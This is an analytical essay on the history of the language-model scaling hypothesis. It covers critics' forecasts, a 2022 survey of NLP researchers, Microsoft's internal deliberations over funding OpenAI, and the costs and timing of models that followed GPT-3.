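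nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps. The writer, a blogger also known as nostalgebraist, spent years generating and reading text from these models.

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
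4. Increases in scale that people can afford make models noticeably more capable.

Only the first step follows from a scaling law, and only if the trend continues beyond the range that researchers have measured. Most researchers accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. The fourth step matters most to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model, because an ability that required a trillion times more compute would be worth nothing to an investor.

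The evidence for the fourth step in 2020 was mainly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Users could show GPT-3 a few examples of a task in their request, and it would often continue correctly without further training. The gwern essay says that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to use natural logarithms. On the same scale, GPT-2's loss would be 2.3 and the reduction about a quarter. The hypothesis survives this correction, since the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss, but the error shows how loosely even a careful enthusiast could connect loss with abilities. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear at this size.

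### What the critics predicted

Critics of scaling made forecasts about what larger models would do and claims about whether such models understand anything or are worth building. Later events can settle the forecasts much more easily than the claims.

nost's forecast was that larger models would do more reliably what small ones already did occasionally. On most of the tests that OpenAI reported, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that other researchers had trained further on each task. BERT-Large had usually seen more examples, though often not many more. Either GPT-3 was much more capable than its results suggested, or 500 times the size had bought very little, and nost thought that OpenAI's tests could not tell which.

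The tests relied on prompting, in which the user describes a task or gives examples and the model continues the text. A larger model might score better because it was better at the task, or only because it was better at guessing which task the user meant. nost cites experiments by another writer, janus, on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often not attempted a translation at all, and a clearer request removed most of the benefit of examples. The ten example sentences had therefore mostly shown the model what to do rather than taught it French.

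From this, nost predicted that future models would automate routine work with language and have a large impact, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would sound more as if they were reasoning, but this would make little difference to what they could do. Nost published the post four months after drafting it, with corrections. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included some tasks on which models improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Nost had thought such sudden improvements were very rare.

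OpenAI's gold-medal result on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 showed that the forecast about reasoning was wrong. By then developers had added reasoning training to next-word prediction, so the result does not prove that size alone would have been enough. The narrower forecast, about models that learn only to predict text, is hard to test because developers stopped relying on that method alone. The criticism of prompting as a measure has held up better and explains much of the initial reaction to GPT-3.

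In the May 2022 review *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, gwern recalls that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the consensus was that the paper was disappointing. The phrase "disappointing paper" is nost's, and nost explains that it referred to how OpenAI had tested the model, not to the model itself. gwern is partisan, and neither writer surveyed opinion. But the 2020 essay concedes that the standard test scores did not show the variety of things GPT-3 could write, so somebody who had only read the paper had little reason to be impressed. According to the review, opinion changed within about six months, once people had seen what GPT-3 wrote for users with access to it. The paper won an award, and some researchers said that the result had been obvious.

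The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning needed too much data, coped badly with unfamiliar situations and would have to be combined with other methods, such as explicit rules. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short descriptions of everyday situations and collected absurd continuations. They concluded that more data would make its language more fluent but would not give it a trustworthy understanding of the world. Their examples poorly predicted what larger models could do, since later ones handled most questions of that kind. But later models also state falsehoods fluently, which supports their doubts about trust. Marcus was also right that deep learning needed a lot of data, as the exponents in the table show, but developers found the data and paid for the computing.

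In October 2020 LeCun, by then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, compared enlarging language models to trying to reach the Moon by building aeroplanes that fly ever higher. He was implying that human-level intelligence would need a different method. Better language models do not refute this, since such aeroplanes would also keep breaking records. The later addition of reasoning training gives his view some support, although developers added that training to large language models rather than replacing them.

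*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argued that large language models string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, absorb prejudices from unchecked text, and use money and energy that could go to other research. These criticisms could hold even if larger models performed well, so the improvements since 2021 do not refute most of them. Costs did keep rising, but a firm that took the paper as a forecast of poor returns would have misread it.

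Believers in scaling also made wrong forecasts, including about how quickly others would come to share their view. The 2020 essay called it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. By the time of the 2022 review, several organisations had built similar models, and DeepMind and Google were prioritising scaling. The review predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. A later note in the text calls this the review's most important mistake, which the success of ChatGPT exposed.

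### How many researchers held these doubts

The best count comes from a survey that Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The published results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

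One statement in the survey, a strong version of the scaling hypothesis, held that existing techniques, with the data and compute that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they had guessed that 47% would. This was the survey's largest gap between guessed and actual agreement.

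The sample is not fully representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and many respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. The statement was also worded so strongly that researchers would have had to disagree even if they expected scale to solve nine important problems out of ten, or expected progress to come from both scale and new techniques. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The 17% figure therefore measures support for scale as a complete solution, and many of the other 83% probably expected larger models to keep improving.

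Other answers show that the doubts were real. Over 72% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale, and half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Most respondents rejected the scaling hypothesis and thought it was much more popular than it was. This does not fit easily with a common explanation for slow recognition, in which people privately believe in an idea but stay quiet because they think everyone else rejects it. However, 73% of the respondents worked in universities, which could not have paid for a model like GPT-3. The delay depended much more on the opinions of a few executives and research directors, whom the survey did not set out to reach.

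### Whether doubt was reasonable in 2019

It was reasonable to doubt the scaling hypothesis on the evidence available in 2019. The published slopes for language were very shallow, and nobody knew which abilities a model would have at a given loss. The gwern essay lists several ways scaling could have failed: it might have required more text than exists, the networks might have stopped improving, or they might have kept memorising facts without learning to reason. No experiment had ruled these out. Even in January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at only about three times the compute GPT-3 later used. Developers have since used several hundred times that much, but with a different balance between model size and data than the paper recommended.

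It was less reasonable to be confident that scaling would fail. Banko and Brill had shown in 2001 that a curve can seem to flatten because the experiment is too small. Hestness and colleagues had found straight-line scaling in four fields and across very different networks. AlexNet had already proved wrong those who judged large networks by the performance of small ones. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote well enough to surprise both gwern and nost.

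Whether it made sense to act on the scaling hypothesis also depended on the cost of testing it. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much arithmetic each year, as in the estimate for AlexNet, the same run would have cost about $14 million at the end of 2017, when the Transformer and the Baidu results were already public. That was far beyond the means of a university group but easily within the research budget of a large technology company, which could have started with a model ten times smaller. Even if the hypothesis had only one chance in ten of being right, such a company had good reason to pay for a test, though an individual researcher had good reason not to stake a career on it. If a model like GPT-3 became feasible at the end of 2017, OpenAI took about two and a half years to recognise the opportunity and build it, and some of that time was build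 lag.

Kaplan and colleagues published their formula before GPT-3 appeared, and it predicted GPT-3's loss closely even though the model was over a hundred times larger than any they had trained. A successful forecast so far outside the measured range is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, and by the summer of 2020 it should have persuaded most people that loss would keep falling for a while. The forecast did not show what the next model would be able to do. To judge that, people had to use GPT-3 themselves or wait for better tests, and the first broad results from BIG-Bench came only in May 2021. Doubts about whether the models understood anything could reasonably last much longer. In 2022, 51% of the researchers surveyed thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but a company did not need to settle that question to see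 that a model was useful.

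## Microsoft's hesitation over OpenAI, 2017 to 2022

Microsoft had enough money to pay for a model like GPT-3 at the end of 2017. But early in 2018 its executives turned down OpenAI's request for cheap computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The executives' emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission as a non-profit and named Microsoft as a co-defendant.

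Litigants chose which emails to publish. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, describes the exhibits filed in early 2026 as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether those claims were right (Fortune, 2026). The emails are still better evidence of what the executives thought at the time than their 2026 testimony, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know how OpenAI would turn out.

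### A request for $300 million of computing

Sam Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed Amazon Web Services among the donors and asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft. Amazon Web Services rents out computers over the internet, and Microsoft's competitor, Azure, was trying to catch up. In 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. Microsoft won OpenAI's business by offering $60 million of computing for the same price. An internal presentation justified the deal mainly by the prestige OpenAI would bring to Azure, so Microsoft could approve it without believing that OpenAI's research would succeed.

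PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the emails that followed. Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive, told colleagues that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. Since OpenAI was paying $10 million, supplying the computing must have cost Microsoft about $25 million, well under half the list price. But OpenAI was using up the computing in half the expected time.

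In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five. The program had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its weights towards those that earn rewards. Nadella congratulated Altman, who then proposed a joint project to take on full teams. The project would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only part of it. That sum would have kept 10,000 graphics chips running for about three years at the earlier deal's list price of $1.15 an hour per chip.

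Jason Zander, who ran Azure, at first favoured the deal. He was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense, and he thought a customer as demanding as OpenAI would force Azure to improve its machines and supply chain. His team then estimated that the deal would lose about $150 million, and Zander told Nadella that this made it "a non-starter". In an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that the cost would be justified only if the deal brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently.

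Altman then proposed a smaller deal in which Microsoft's games division, Xbox, would sponsor the Dota research and OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property in return. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the computing, which would cost $35 million to $50 million.

### What the executives doubted

The discussion resumed in January 2018. In an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Nadella wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. He also wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams or any of its other customers. He had heard that Musk thought OpenAI was close to major breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

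Some of the replies concerned the technology. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He listed some developments that would change his mind but thought none of them likely. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had seen no sign of such a breakthrough when he visited OpenAI about a year earlier. They were right that AGI was not imminent, but OpenAI could produce something very valuable long before it came close to AGI, so this was a poor test of whether to fund it. Musk's claim, as Nadella relayed it, was so bold that rejecting it gave little reason not to fund OpenAI.

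The executives wrote more about what Microsoft would get out of the deal. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of chips, and saw little benefit to Microsoft's brand so far. Nadella objected that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing for its own work. Publicity had also become awkward, because Microsoft's marketing staff believed Nadella opposed promoting machines that beat humans. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had suggested to OpenAI that they work on AI that helps people instead, but sensed little interest.

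The terms were also a serious obstacle, since Microsoft would have made a large loss with no share in whatever OpenAI produced. But Microsoft also declined the Xbox proposal, which had cut the request to about a sixth or less of its original size and added intellectual property, so price alone does not explain the refusal. The executives placed a low value on OpenAI's technology, at least in the form then on offer, a program for playing games. The Xbox proposal was an imperfect test of this, because a games division had to justify the expense from its own budget, and most of the benefit might have gone to other parts of the company.

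Some at Microsoft, however, feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. Tanzer had noticed that OpenAI's staff were visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that they might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with a competitor. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce nothing of unique value. Scott wanted OpenAI's goodwill but was not sure that it alone was worth the price.

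Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. Microsoft's executives had foreseen that a competitor would get the work, but they had worried about a different competitor. The main risk they discussed was damage to Azure's reputation, and they were not willing to lose $150 million to avoid it.

At most, the emails show that Microsoft passed up an early chance to work closely with the people who later built GPT-3. Its refusal can't be read as a judgment on large language models, since the emails are about a game and the cost of playing it, and the first GPT model did not appear until June 2018.

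### Google's lead and the first billion

In 2018 OpenAI began planning a commercial arm. Scott's first reaction, in a March 2018 email, was to wonder whether OpenAI's donors knew about it. He testified in 2026 that he had worried the talks would be "a big distraction", according to GeekWire. Later in 2018, he learned over dinner with Altman that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new company that would cap its investors' profits. The investors included Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member who had earlier donated to OpenAI. A non-profit has no shares to sell, so the new company gave Microsoft its first chance to buy a stake in the results of OpenAI's work instead of subsidising it.

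On 12 June 2019 Scott explained his change of mind to Nadella and to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, in an email published as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). He wrote that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's research group Google Brain while they competed over "game-playing" stunts. He said they had since used the infrastructure built for those contests to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) reported on it for Fortune in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

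Scott's example was BERT-Large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google already had BERT at least six months before Microsoft's engineers began training their own version. The engineers had the design to work from, but training took about six months because their infrastructure was not good enough. Google therefore had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

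Google's progress moved Microsoft to act in 2019, after the threat of losing OpenAI to Amazon had failed to do so in 2018. That threat was hypothetical and concerned one customer, whereas Google was measurably improving products that competed with Microsoft's, and Microsoft had struggled to catch up. The failed shortcut with BERT was probably more persuasive than any published scaling law because the evidence came from Microsoft's own engineers and showed what the company lacked.

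The executives seem to have missed one benefit of the Dota proposal. A program that plays a video game was worth little to Microsoft, but the experience of running thousands of chips on one training task was later useful for language models too. Zander saw part of this in 2017, when he expected the project to improve Azure's machines, but he could not estimate the value of that benefit.

Scott was writing to persuade, so he may have exaggerated the danger in his email. According to Nadella's later testimony, Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than bet on OpenAI. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, the day he received it, and told her that it explained why he wanted the investment. This is strong evidence that Google's lead mattered to him. Forecasts of returns may also have mattered, since most of the email is blacked out and the missing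 parts could include some.

Scott and Hood asked the board for $1 billion that month. Their memo described Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and warned that building its own programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because the company lacked experience and talent. In 2018 Scott had complained about being a mere supplier of chips, but he now presented that role as a way to learn. He wanted a customer whose needs would show Azure's engineers what to build, as Google's own researchers did for Google.

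Nadella gave a further reason under oath years later, saying that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. This may well be true, but he said it after those models had succeeded, and the published part of Scott's email deals much more with infrastructure than with OpenAI's choice of method.

The July 2019 contract also dealt with most of the objections from 2018. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, develop supercomputers with Microsoft and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the results. Microsoft received a commercial licence to the technology and an option to invest a second billion. It had contributed 85% of the capital in OpenAI's new company, enough for an effective veto over major decisions. Altman had offered nothing like this in 2017, so it is impossible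 to tell how much of Microsoft's reversal came from a higher opinion of OpenAI and how much from a better deal.

According to TechCentral.ie, Microsoft invested a year and a half after its refusal. A model like GPT-3 probably became feasible at about the time of the refusal, so Microsoft's recognition lag for such a model was also roughly a year and a half. The build lag was shorter. Microsoft and OpenAI assembled their first supercomputer, with 10,000 graphics chips, in about six months, according to Digital Today, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. The Dota request would have paid for about as many chips, though of an older kind. Microsoft already had the means to supply such a machine in 2017.

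Other investors were slower still or stayed out. Quartz (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that some had passed on OpenAI before Microsoft backed it. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the capital, everyone else had contributed less than $200 million, although Altman had been trying to raise $500 million. The emails therefore come from an unusually willing investor, and those who declined may have waited longer or had different doubts.

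### What the investment could return

When Hood considered returns in 2019, she focused mostly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. She observed that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was larger than 90% of public companies and so hardly a constraint. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling Azure computing than from its capped share of the profits.

Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an anonymous dossier that cites a court order in the case, lists the maximum return on each of Microsoft's three main investments. The last column below shows the investment divided by that maximum, which is the lowest chance of success at which the investment would break even, assuming for simplicity that Microsoft would receive either the maximum or nothing.

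| Investment | Amount | Maximum return | Multiple | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | 5% |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | 17% |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 | 17% |
| All three | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 | 14% |

The table omits Azure revenue, which would lower the required chance of success, and the years of waiting, which would raise it. Even so, the 2019 investment could make sense to someone who thought OpenAI would very probably fail. Scott could have remained just as sceptical about AGI and still supported the investment. The Dota deal had no such upside, because Microsoft's loss was nearly certain and its gain was mostly publicity.

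The total of $92 billion also appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire describes it as a projected return, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target. Since it equals the sum of the three maximums, it was probably the most the contracts initially allowed, rather than the return anyone expected. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft invested because it confidently forecast profits.

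### Ten billion dollars before ChatGPT

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose this until January 2023. Anyone who followed only its announcements would have thought it had waited three and a half years between its first and second investments. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money" quickly and was willing to move far from the proposed terms.

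In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote to his executives, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft". People Matters and other outlets quoted the email during the trial. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a much smaller company, for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft ended up in the stronger position. Microsoft was considering its largest investment in OpenAI seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that drew most other investors' attention, on 30 November 2022.

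Nadella, who in 2018 had been unable to see what OpenAI's research could do for Microsoft, now feared that it would become so important that OpenAI would take most of the value. The comparison with IBM makes sense only if he expected OpenAI's models to matter about as much as an operating system. The terms remained in doubt, particularly how much control Microsoft would keep.

The tradeoffs had also changed. In 2019 the competitive threat had come from Google, but the competitor in Nadella's email was OpenAI, the partner he was about to fund. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce chips. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was handing much of its core development to another company. An investor can accept that a technology works and still hesitate for reasons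 like these.

Expected sales mattered more to Microsoft's decision than they had in 2019. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told staff to reach $100 million in revenue in 2022 because Nadella and Scott required it before they would invest again. Her account is second-hand, but it draws on notes from the time. Reaching the target could show that customers were willing to pay for language models, which nobody had yet established on a large scale. It would not show that Microsoft would recover its money, because $100 million was only 1% of the planned investment.

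The two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022 and completed the $10 billion deal in January 2023, almost two months after ChatGPT's release. The published emails do not rule out that ChatGPT's success influenced the amount or the terms, but it cannot have given Microsoft the idea. Microsoft's recognition came by April 2022, about nine months before it committed the money.

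## GPT-3 and the laboratories that could have followed it, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, it described the method in enough detail for others to copy. Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, and Facebook all had the money and engineers to build something larger. By July, some people expected them to start projects a hundred times larger within months. The first model to come close to that size was OpenAI's own GPT-4, which finished training more than two years later.

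### The forecast of a hundredfold increase

The most detailed forecast, from July 2020, put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. The forecaster rounded their combined total down to $100 billion a year. A model with 100 times GPT-3's training compute might cost $1 billion, or 1% of that total. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. In the forecaster's view, executives only had to stop treating language research as a curiosity and start asking when it would make a profit.

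At GPT-3's price, 100 times the compute would cost $500 million, so the $1 billion would also cover staff and mistakes. The price might also fall. The forecaster calculated that GPT-3's chips had cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, the amount of arithmetic a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. A gaming card could in theory do the same work for $25, though the forecaster doubted anyone could use such cards so efficiently.

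The forecast also considered what might stop a company that was willing to pay.

| Possible obstacle | Estimate | Forecaster's view |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the scaling law | Expected at about three times GPT-3's compute | Perhaps only a result of testing on short texts |
| Length of text | GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens at once, and the cost of reading more rises with the square of the length | Models would probably not read whole novels |
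| Training data | 1,000 times the compute would call for 10 trillion tokens | The world's books alone contain more |
| Connecting the chips | About 500 chips for GPT-3, 500,000 for a model 1,000 times larger | Possibly serious, and likely to take more than months to solve |
| Supply of chips | GPT-3's chips were about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres | Several projects could exhaust the supply |
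| Competition | Rival models would push profits towards zero | Unlikely to matter while there was so much human work to replace |
| Running costs | About $2 a page for a model 1,000 times larger | Still very cheap |

The chip estimate was hard to reconcile with a timetable of months. If GPT-3 had used 1% of a quarter's sales, a project 100 times the size would have needed everything Nvidia sold to data centres in three months, and three companies each running one would have needed nine months' supply. Other customers would also have wanted chips. Even if every executive had agreed with the forecast immediately, the build lag would probably have been a year or more.

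The scaling law was expected to fail at some point, which looked like a more basic problem, but gwern replied that the estimate of that point was very vague and that it could be up to a hundred times further out. GPT-3 also processed twice as much text at once as the models in the original experiments, which probably moved the limit further away. A company could test this with a model ten times larger before spending $1 billion.

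### What the developers built instead

Nine months after the forecast, nobody had announced a model trained with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had announced a model with many times GPT-3's parameter count, but each token passed through only a small part of the network, so training it took much less compute than one would expect from its size.

The forecaster then conceded that events had fallen far short of the prediction, and blamed the mistake on assuming that other people would react to GPT-3 the same way. The forecaster had changed careers because of the model and knew of nobody else who had, even among people already worried about AI. The forecaster still believed that companies could run projects orders of magnitude larger, but thought that persuading people to pay for them had proved much harder than expected. A model ten times larger still seemed possible within 18 months.

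The table shows how training compute grew. The figures for the last three models are close to Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for GPT-4 is the least certain because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | By January 2020 | January 2020 (paper only) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.35 |
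| GPT-3 | OpenAI | By May 2020 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2 |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

PaLM nearly met the weaker prediction if the 18 months are counted from the retraction, but was three months late if they are counted from the original forecast. OpenAI, which had built GPT-3, came close to the hundredfold increase with GPT-4 after 27 months of work with Microsoft's funding. None of the companies forecast to overtake OpenAI had trained a model close to that size by then.

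The forecaster could not have known about Gopher when writing the retraction in spring 2021. DeepMind had finished the model about four months earlier but did not publish it until December 2021. To outsiders, Gopher appeared to come 19 months after GPT-3, when the actual gap was seven months. Gopher used only twice GPT-3's compute, so knowing about it would not have made the forecast correct, but it would have shown that at least one laboratory had responded quickly.

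GPT-4's 67-fold increase in compute over 27 months was about 6.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase in 18 months would have required more than 20-fold a year. Even that would not have been a jump by the strict definition. At the earlier pace of 4.3-fold a year estimated by MIT FutureTech, compute would have grown a hundredfold in 3.2 years, so the imagined model would have arrived only 1.7 years ahead of trend. Ben Cottier, who studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than people had expected. This is a rough average of three estimates ranging from 2 to 25 months, all far below ten years.

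gwern explained the pause after GPT-3 by the kind of budget it had used. An industrial computer science laboratory could pay for GPT-3 out of ordinary research money, and by 2020 that money was enough for a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Another step of the same size would cost far more than such laboratories usually spent on one experiment, though still a small fraction of the cost of a failed drug or a European fusion reactor. gwern thought that nobody with access to such sums believed in scaling strongly enough to ask for them, and that OpenAI itself was busy turning into a software business.

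This account fits what happened at Microsoft, where the $1 billion for OpenAI had to go through the chief financial officer and the board. The companies' total spending was large compared with $1 billion, but the people who understood GPT-3 best mostly controlled budgets of a few million dollars. One reader of the forecast wondered how many people at Google could approve even $15 million.

### What GPT-3 and its copies cost

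GPT-3 also cost more than the forecast assumed. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them met its definition of a GPT-3-like model, which is a network that predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, reading public sources and consulting about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

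The best comparison is with OPT-175B, which Meta built as a copy of GPT-3 and released to researchers in May 2022. On average, it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on the 14 tests for which both developers reported results.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
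| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier was 90% confident that the true costs lay within these ranges. The earlier figure of $5 million is at the bottom of the range for GPT-3's final run, and it leaves out the experiments before that run. If chip prices had followed the trend used for AlexNet, the final run would have cost about $33 million at the end of 2017, and all the computing, including the experiments, about $135 million. Google could still have paid, but only by treating the project as a major investment.

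The table also suggests a financial reason to wait. At GPT-3's price, a final run with 100 times the compute would have cost $1.2 billion in 2020. At OPT-175B's price, the same compute would have cost about $170 million two years later. Rethink Priorities attributes part of the saving to a newer Nvidia chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. Engineers had also made the work easier by publishing software for training across many chips.

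Better methods further reduced the cost of matching GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Using these laws, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about four times as much text as GPT-3, would match GPT-3's expected loss with a third of the compute.

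A company that waited until 2022 could therefore have bought much more for its money, but it would have lost two years of experience and relied on others to do the work that made waiting worthwhile. There is little evidence that Google or DeepMind reasoned this way. Gopher and PaLM both used the older balance between model size and amount of training text, so neither laboratory had been waiting for the better method.

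### Why the followers took so long

Small and large organisations faced very different obstacles. Rethink Priorities concludes that the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was access to computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train them. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, was already convinced of GPT-3's value and set out to copy it. The group had free use of chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, but by February 2022 it had trained only a model of 20 billion parameters, with less than a third of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI had no recognition lag, because a full copy was not yet feasible for it.

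Google and DeepMind had the money and skill to build a model like GPT-3, but the study found that their researchers did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improved. Once they had learned both from GPT-3, the two laboratories built their own models with engineers, data and chips they already had. Slow recognition therefore caused most of the delay at the richest laboratories, whereas universities and volunteers did not follow OpenAI because they lacked computing power.

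Some smaller companies moved faster than Google, which supports this reading. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised a reported $34.5 million in venture capital by the time it announced a model of 178 billion parameters in August 2021. Cottier estimates that the model finished training that June, about five months before PaLM. Such a project was a far greater financial risk for AI21 Labs than for Google, which could easily afford it. The South Korean internet company Naver announced a Korean model of 204 billion parameters even earlier, in May 2021, though it is uncertain whether this model was as capable as GPT-3.

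Meta's delay was also mostly due to a late start. It published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, but the project took only 78 days and preparing the release took about four more months, so work must have begun about 16 months after OpenAI's announcement. Meta's researchers said their purpose was to let outside researchers study such a model, and a copy offered Meta less than a new design would have, so the late start does not show that they doubted GPT-3.

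Rethink Priorities ranks publicity as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing and free software. Most of the publicity came from users' posts about GPT-3 rather than from the paper. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the publicity or of private conversations between laboratories.

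### Google Brain and DeepMind

In July 2020 gwern argued that neither of Google's two main AI groups believed in scaling as OpenAI did. In gwern's view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation, though it would build a very large model for a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind was interested in AGI, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected to achieve it by imitating the human brain one part at a time. Each part might have to be very large, but researchers would have to invent it first, so enlarging a simple network was not an obvious route.

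*Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, similarly reports that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind. It quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his colleagues dismissing OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". They valued scientific ideas above engineering, and GPT-3 was mainly an engineering achievement.

The people who built Gopher remember more interest in large language models than this suggests. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the team had begun enlarging language models soon after he arrived, for research on how AI systems could communicate with people and help supervise other systems. GPT-3 then gave the work an "organizational push". This early start explains how DeepMind could finish a better model in only seven months, when GPT-3 itself had taken about three months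 to build.

Both accounts can be true, because an organisation as large as DeepMind can contain a team that wants to scale and leaders with other priorities. The team had recognised the opportunity by late 2019 but seems to have received full support only after GPT-3. Cottier also considers it plausible that researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were about equally aware of what larger models might do, and that OpenAI was more willing to bet on them. If so, DeepMind's delay was due more to hesitation than to ignorance.

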